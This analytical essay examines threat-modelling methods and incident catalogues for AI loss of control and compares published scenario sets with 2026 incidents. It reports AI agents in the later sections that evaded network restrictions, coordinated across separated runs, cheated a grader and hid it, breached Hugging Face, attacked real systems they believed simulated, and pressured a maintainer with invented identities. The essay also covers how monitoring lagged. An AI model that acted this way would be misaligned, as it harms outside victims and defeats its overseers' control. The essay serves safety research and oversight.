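The higher recall in 2018 doesn't show that people had become better at STRIDE, because those students had worked on the home-monitoring system throughout their course and the researchers used different reference lists. Precision was low in 2022 partly because a few teams listed many threats without describing them, and Mbaka and Tuma marked those threats as incorrect.

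All these participants were students, and professionals may do better. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied practitioners in the car industry, though only 15 according to Tuma's preprint. They compared STRIDE with a variant in which analysts first work out which assets matter. Both groups found the same number of threats in a given time, but the group using the variant found twice as many high-priority ones. Recall doesn't capture this difference, because it counts trivial and disastrous threats equally.

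### Who decides what there was to find

A company may have dealt with every threat it found using STRIDE, but if its analysts performed like the students in the first study, they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats on the reference list. The method's checklists contained all of those threats. A structured search that finds no further threats is therefore weak evidence that none remain.

The students could report a threat once instead of repeating it for every similar part. Scandariato and colleagues allowed for this shortcut when they measured recall, so the shortcut alone doesn't explain why recall was low. Without it, the average diagram would have produced 214 threats, and one analyst working at the students' pace would have needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram.

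Using several teams might reduce the number of missed threats. In the two categories with the most missed threats, Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. If each team had a 36 per cent chance of finding each threat, independently of the others, five teams would together find about 89 per cent of the threats (1 − 0.64⁵). Combining published lists of AI risks would probably help less, because they tend to have the same gaps.

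But even 89 per cent would be a share of a list that two researchers drew up from STRIDE's checklists. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in those checklists, so a real threat that wasn't in them would have lowered a team's precision without raising its recall. The two researchers initially disagreed about fewer than 4 per cent of the 260 threats they reviewed, but this shows only that they applied their criteria consistently.

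The same problem would affect a test of loss-of-control scenarios. Researchers could give new teams the coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues studied and score them against the roughly 250 loss scenarios from that study. A team with 90 per cent recall would have found most of those scenarios, but the score wouldn't show whether the team had considered harm to the public, which the original analysis excluded.

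STRIDE can still be worth using. In the third year of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Before, all four neglected how the system should verify users' identities, although their instructions mentioned it. Afterwards, they covered this in detail and often also considered how the system could prove its own identity to customers. The researchers draw only tentative conclusions, since there were just four teams and no comparison group.

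### A catalogue of observed attacks

ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. MITRE began it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders in Windows networks, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ATT&CK groups behaviour by "tactics", the attacker's immediate aims, such as obtaining passwords. Each tactic has "techniques", the ways attackers achieve that aim, and many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. The version for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

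STRIDE prompts analysts to imagine what could happen to a particular system, whereas most entries in ATT&CK come from reports of real intrusions. MITRE (2020), which builds the catalogue, explains that this keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use. It also accepts some techniques from security researchers if attackers seem likely to adopt them.

Security software companies often describe how much of ATT&CK their products cover. "Full coverage" usually means the product has at least one detection rule for every technique in the catalogue. An attacker may still carry out a listed technique in a way the rule doesn't detect, or use a technique that nobody has reported. If a product covered all 227 techniques and MITRE then added five more, its coverage would fall to 98 per cent, although attackers might have been using those five for years.

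MITRE says victims never publicly report the vast majority of discovered incidents, so it relies on contributions from people who investigate intrusions or test companies' defences. Contributors can often describe a technique without revealing sensitive details about the victim, which lets others learn from incidents that remain confidential. The October 2026 release credits 12 contributors and adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and campaigns against US water utilities.

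Shared data can still be unrepresentative. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre that works with industry, collects reports of techniques that security companies have observed. It warns that two analysts may classify the same event differently, and that relying on the companies' data introduces bias. A technique can therefore appear common because these companies are good at detecting it.

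### AI threats without an attacker

MITRE has a separate catalogue called ATLAS, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe as a knowledge base of what adversaries do to systems that use AI. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, they report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add or update material on AI agents, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

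ATLAS includes some techniques that have never been used in a real attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) sets out three levels of evidence for a technique. The lowest, "feasible", requires only that the technique has worked in research, while the highest, "realized", requires that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. If an AI agent copied itself to another company's servers without being told to, the event would be real but would count as "realized" only if MITRE treated the agent itself as the threat actor.

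Even a study of an autonomous agent can focus on human attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and used ATLAS to identify the techniques adversaries depend on. This is useful to a company worried about criminals taking over its agent, but much less useful to one worried about what the agent might do on its own.

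OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, comes closer to loss of control in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The tenth risk, "Rogue Agents", involves misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Its example is a 2025 "meltdown" at Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted a user's live database with no human attacker involved.

Security companies interpret the tenth risk on OWASP's list differently. Indusface reads it as misalignment that develops without an attacker, while Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes "compromised or malicious agents" that act as insider threats. OWASP's own description fits Indusface's reading better. A company that prepared only for compromised agents could think it had dealt with the risk and still have no plan for an agent that became misaligned without outside interference.

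Chin prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" for AI because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. For active loss of control, analysts can avoid this problem by treating the AI system as the attacker. Suppose they apply STRIDE to a company where an agent manages the passwords. When they consider denial of service for the password store, they would ask who could lock the staff out. If they count the agent as a possible attacker, they will probably think of the four-minute lockout described earlier.

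Threat modelling based on a data-flow diagram doesn't work for passive loss of control. Suppose a library lets a well-behaved AI system choose all its new books, and ten years later nobody on the staff knows how to choose them. Nobody has pretended to be someone else, changed data without permission or gained powers they weren't given. The library has lost a skill, which the data-flow diagram doesn't include.

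### Why the arithmetic of cyber risk doesn't carry over

Analysts can estimate the risk of a cyberattack by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps, much as Carlsmith did with six claims about power-seeking AI. ATT&CK provides a standard way to divide up attacks, and decades of reports on intrusions provide evidence for estimating the probabilities. Organisations such as SaferAI have used this approach to model how people might misuse AI for cyberattacks.

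Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of this procedure breaks down for loss of control. Analysts have no agreed way to divide a pathway into steps, so one might describe an agent's escape in four steps and another in eight. If both gave every step a probability of about 50 per cent, the first would put the overall probability of escape at 6 per cent and the second at 0.4 per cent. They could reconcile their figures by giving the smaller steps higher probabilities, but they have no standard list to guide them.

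There are also no catastrophic cases to count. Their absence doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly over a short period. If the chance of a catastrophe were 63 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of getting through three years without one, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. By the usual 5 per cent statistical standard, three years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only annual risks above about 63 per cent. AI systems also change so quickly that those years might be a poor guide to the next one.

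The third difficulty is that analysts need to know how likely an AI system is to attempt something harmful. They can assume that a human intruder wants to get in, but for an AI agent they need tests of its "propensities", or behavioural tendencies. Carlucci and colleagues consider these tests too immature to supply reliable numbers. If the chance that an agent tries to escape could be anywhere from one in a hundred to one in a million, the final estimate will be uncertain by a factor of at least 10,000, however much is known about the other steps.

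These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for catastrophic loss of control today. But the lack of an agreed set of steps may be temporary, since cybersecurity also had no ATT&CK before 2013.

### Starting with smaller incidents

A catalogue of steps towards AI loss of control could begin with incidents that did little harm. Many ATT&CK techniques, such as obtaining stored passwords, can occur in a minor intrusion as well as a disastrous one. The catalogue might include an agent using a password that nobody gave it, continuing after someone told it to stop, or altering a log. It could borrow ATLAS's levels of evidence to separate behaviour in laboratory tests from behaviour in ordinary use, as long as the highest level didn't require a human attacker.

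To build it, companies would have to share incidents they might prefer to keep quiet. California's duty to report a loss of control applies only when it causes death or injury, so companies would have to report most of the useful cases voluntarily. MITRE separates a technique from sensitive details about the victim, which could help here because a company could describe how its agent obtained a password without naming the customer whose data was at risk.

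A longer list of incidents wouldn't be enough to estimate probabilities. Twenty reports of agents altering logs would be alarming if they came from 2,000 tasks and much less so if they came from 2 billion. Companies would also have to report how many tasks their agents had carried out, including those where nothing went wrong.

The catalogue should also record which steps happened together. If four steps each occur in 1 per cent of tasks and are independent, all four will occur together in one task in 100 million. But an agent trying to stay in operation might take all four for that purpose. If the steps always occurred together, all four would occur in one task in 100.

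Small incidents also can't show whether a more capable system would take steps nobody has seen, or whether safeguards that stopped a weak agent would stop a strong one. Passive loss of control would rarely produce an incident at all. When a hospital's last experienced scheduler retires and AI takes over the work, the hospital has no reason to file a report, even if it can no longer arrange surgery without the system.

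## Comparing scenario sets with the incidents of 2026

Analysts can also use incidents to test previously published scenarios. The most closely studied incident so far happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The breach was far from catastrophic, but it was serious enough that a good list of scenarios should cover it.

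### The breach

The agents were taking part in cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

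OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to a test. The test had 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the breach. Most agents had already cheated to get an answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found the answer. Some agents refused to join in and called the hacking unethical. Another had doubts but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

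A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

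### The panel's three conditions

Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio says in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that in the summer of 2026 "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The goal was to pass the test by any means, the capability was skill at hacking, and the environment had weaknesses the agents could exploit.

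The panel neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. OpenAI stopped these agents, but that doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

Tucker and colleagues question why the panel chose this case for its first brief and presented it as a problem of AI agents. OpenAI's findings give them some support. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI also found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, so the goal was a problem too.

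### Five sets and three questions

The table compares the breach with five scenario sets that appeared before the breach became public. For each set, it lists separately whether the set has a class that covers the event, whether it describes a similar case, and whether it suggests something a company could do or watch for.

| Scenario set | Class that fits | Similar case | Safeguard or warning sign |
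|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues (2022) | yes, misaligned networks of agents | no | nothing specific |
| Critch and Russell (2023) | yes, but it's debatable which | partly, a leak from a company's safety work | one that fits, but for another class |
| Stix and colleagues (November 2025) | yes, "deviation" | none of this size among the 12 they plotted | advice on testing |
| Institute for Security and Technology (February 2026) | yes, several indicators | partly, in an earlier exercise | yes, warning signs |
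| Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) | yes for the slow response, no for the harm to outsiders | partly, an internal agent and a lost warning | yes, both |

All five have a class that fits at least part of the event. The three values that respondents to Kilian and colleagues' survey rated most likely (development in the US or Western Europe, misaligned goals and system failures) all apply here, but together they would fit almost any serious accident at an American AI company. The closest of the study's four futures, "Shadow Intelligent Networks", describes a whole society some decades from now.

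Where the breach fits in Critch and Russell's tree depends on what counts as the technology. If it is the internal research model behind most of the breach, the class is "bigger than expected", since OpenAI never meant to release that model and its creators may not have expected it to affect society. If it is OpenAI's models in general, the class is "wilful indifference", since the company expects them to be both important and risky. That is a harsh label for a company that was running tests to choose its safeguards. The tree also concerns harm to a whole society, which the breach did not cause.

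Stix and colleagues would call the breach a "deviation", because OpenAI could end it by stopping the runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's seven indicators match the details more closely. One is "autonomous efforts to obtain external resources beyond authorized boundaries". Another, manipulation, includes "coordination with other AI systems that circumvents human control", which describes the agents' messages well.

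### How close the written cases came

In Critch and Russell's story of artificial hate speech, as in the breach, a company makes something dangerous for a safety purpose and keeps it internal, but it gets out. The text in the story is passive and leaks, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for ways out and helped each other find them.

The 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted are all far more costly than the 2026 incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercises had the right setting, an AI laboratory, and had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do.

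The closest match is in Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis, which appeared when OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for weeks without the public knowing. One of its patterns is a stop command that comes too late because a warning got lost. OpenAI describes much the same thing, with one team seeing the signs in May and another responding in July without understanding them. But the study's main diagram showed only a single coding agent in everyday use within the company, so it included neither a group of agents in separate tests nor an outside victim like Hugging Face.

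### Which sets led to something useful

After the breach, OpenAI addressed Carlucci and colleagues' concerns about who has the authority to pause a model and how quickly staff respond to alerts. It clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes are evidence that the concerns were justified, but not that the study influenced OpenAI, since OpenAI's account doesn't mention it.

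Stix and colleagues sensibly advise basing tests on the setting where a system will be used, but a company could follow this advice carefully and still never ask what might go wrong during the test itself.

Critch and Russell's proposal for an institution that monitors how computing systems interact around the world might have helped. For several days, Hugging Face knew about an intruder it couldn't identify, while OpenAI had the agents but hadn't connected them to the breach. But Critch and Russell proposed the institution for harms from technology that no unified group created, and a unified group clearly created this technology. A planner who classified the breach correctly and looked only at the remedies for that class would have missed this proposal, the most relevant one.

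### A class is not a prediction

Critch and Russell's tree is designed to have a class for every case, so it was certain to have one for each of the 2026 incidents. Fitting an incident into a class is evidence of foresight only if the class would have excluded many other events. The "Deviation" class excludes disasters but includes almost every minor failure of an AI system to follow instructions.

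The first public account of the breach shows how easily people can match an event to a forecast. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it didn't know which model was involved or who was behind it, but it said the intrusion matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". After OpenAI's announcement five days later, the same events looked like an example of agents acting on their own. Within a week, forecasters of AI-assisted crime and forecasters of escaped AI could each have cited the breach as a case they had predicted.

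The title of the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) makes a similar claim. In February the institute had described kinds of behaviour and collected examples of each. This work was useful, but its indicators didn't specify where such behaviour would next cause harm, or to whom.

Hindsight also makes the match look better because we know which parts of a document to read. Carlucci and colleagues listed 35 patterns, and the one about a lost warning stands out only now. A company that had time to fix only five problems in June might reasonably have left it out. A fairer test would give the sets to people before the next incident, ask them which safeguards to install first, and check afterward whether those safeguards would have helped.

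OpenAI's own figures may have the same problem. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation it improved its monitoring for exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so part of that extra warning time may come from knowing what the agents had done.

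### Agents that were told the targets weren't real

Other incidents from 2026 test different parts of the lists. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one incident, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Claude had noted in its reasoning that this would be an actual attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the setting was staged.

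The panel's three conditions don't fit this case neatly. Claude had the capability and the environment allowed the attack, but it is debatable whether the goal was misaligned, since the task was to find a way in and the instructions described the targets as fake. An analyst who built scenarios only by combining those conditions might leave this case out. If the analysts draw Claude as a controller, the case clearly fits the formal version of STPA that Thomas developed, as an example of a controller acting on wrong information.

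The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions in its cybersecurity tests, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. This outsider's refusal stopped the attack, but a diagram of who controls what inside an AI company would probably leave them out.

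### From scenarios to warning signs

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to detect threats early. The Institute for Security and Technology adapted it to AI, using "indicator" for a type of behaviour that might signal loss of control and "indication" for documented evidence that such behaviour has occurred. Five of its indicators are scheming, deception, self-preserving behaviour, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of an unintended goal) and drift in a model's behaviour.

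An analyst can derive such signs from a pathway by asking what someone could observe at each step. In the invented example of a cloud-computing agent that copies itself, the company could watch for unusual requests for permission to open accounts and unexplained bills for rented machines. It would ignore signs that appear only after the copies are out of reach or that occur constantly for innocent reasons. If nobody has written a pathway, nobody will derive its signs or monitor for them.

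All seven of the institute's indicators describe something an AI system does. Yet the institute expects loss of control to emerge "gradually rather than instantaneously", with AI gaining influence over society, the economy and decisions. In the earlier example, companies hand their purchasing and hiring to well-behaved AI over fifteen years. The systems show none of the seven behaviours, so the warning level would stay at 0, normal operation, until the government found that it couldn't switch them off. An indicator suited to this scenario would measure what people can still do without AI, such as the share of food distributors that could manage a week of deliveries.

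Signs that describe the company would also help with active loss. According to the institute's August analysis, the three groups of incidents shared these conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. A company can check all of these before an agent does anything wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities. That is right, but OpenAI's case was partly simpler, because it already had monitors and wasn't running them on these tests.

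Even good indicators need clear rules for combining them. The institute rated the summer's incidents at level 2 on its scale, which runs to 5. Its February report defines level 3 as "multiple production incidents showing consistent patterns across different deployments or use cases". The August analysis describes several incidents with the same causes and main indicator. These seem to meet the definition of level 3, unless an incident that starts in a test doesn't count as a production incident.

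The criteria for level 4 include the "convergence of three or more indicators in a single case", and the UK AI Security Institute found three in the British case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The criteria also include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, without specifying whether all of these must be present. If they must, the British case doesn't qualify, because the institute found no evidence of harm. A government that tied emergency powers to this scale would need to decide beforehand whether every criterion must be met.

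The rating can also depend on when someone makes it. On 6 August, the institute linked the Hugging Face breach to two indicators. OpenAI's full account of how the agents worked together came out on 26 August. A rating based on that account would probably add manipulation as a third, because that indicator covers unauthorised coordination between AI systems.

### Counting incidents on social media

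The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches online posts for incidents. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute funds the project.

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts containing screenshots of exchanges with AI systems or links to them. They removed duplicates and kept incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. From more than 183,420 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026, they identified 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can count as an incident, so 300 incidents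 in a month doesn't mean 300 losses of control in the Safety Report's sense.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But people may also have been giving agents more work, so the count doesn't show whether each task had become riskier. The July figure is even harder to interpret, because news of the Hugging Face breach may have led people to look for misbehaviour and post about it.

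Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many professional users of AI are there, and because the Replit incident first came to light there. They point out that databases built from news stories favour dramatic events and can take months to add a case. But a sample from X includes only behaviour that someone noticed, had a transcript of and wanted to publish, so it will miss the most successful concealment and most of companies' internal tests. OpenAI's agents left their first message on 12 May, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's involvement until late July. The sample will also miss passive loss of control, which produces no transcript to post.

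A separate list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has only 44 entries because it includes only cases where an agent clearly and knowingly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent both went beyond its task and used deception. The difference between 44 and 698 comes largely from the rules for inclusion, so neither number shows how common such behaviour is.

Companies can calculate how often incidents occur because they know how many runs they examined. The three incidents Anthropic found affected six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate applies only to Anthropic's own tests and to one kind of incident, but the company could repeat the search next year and compare the rates.
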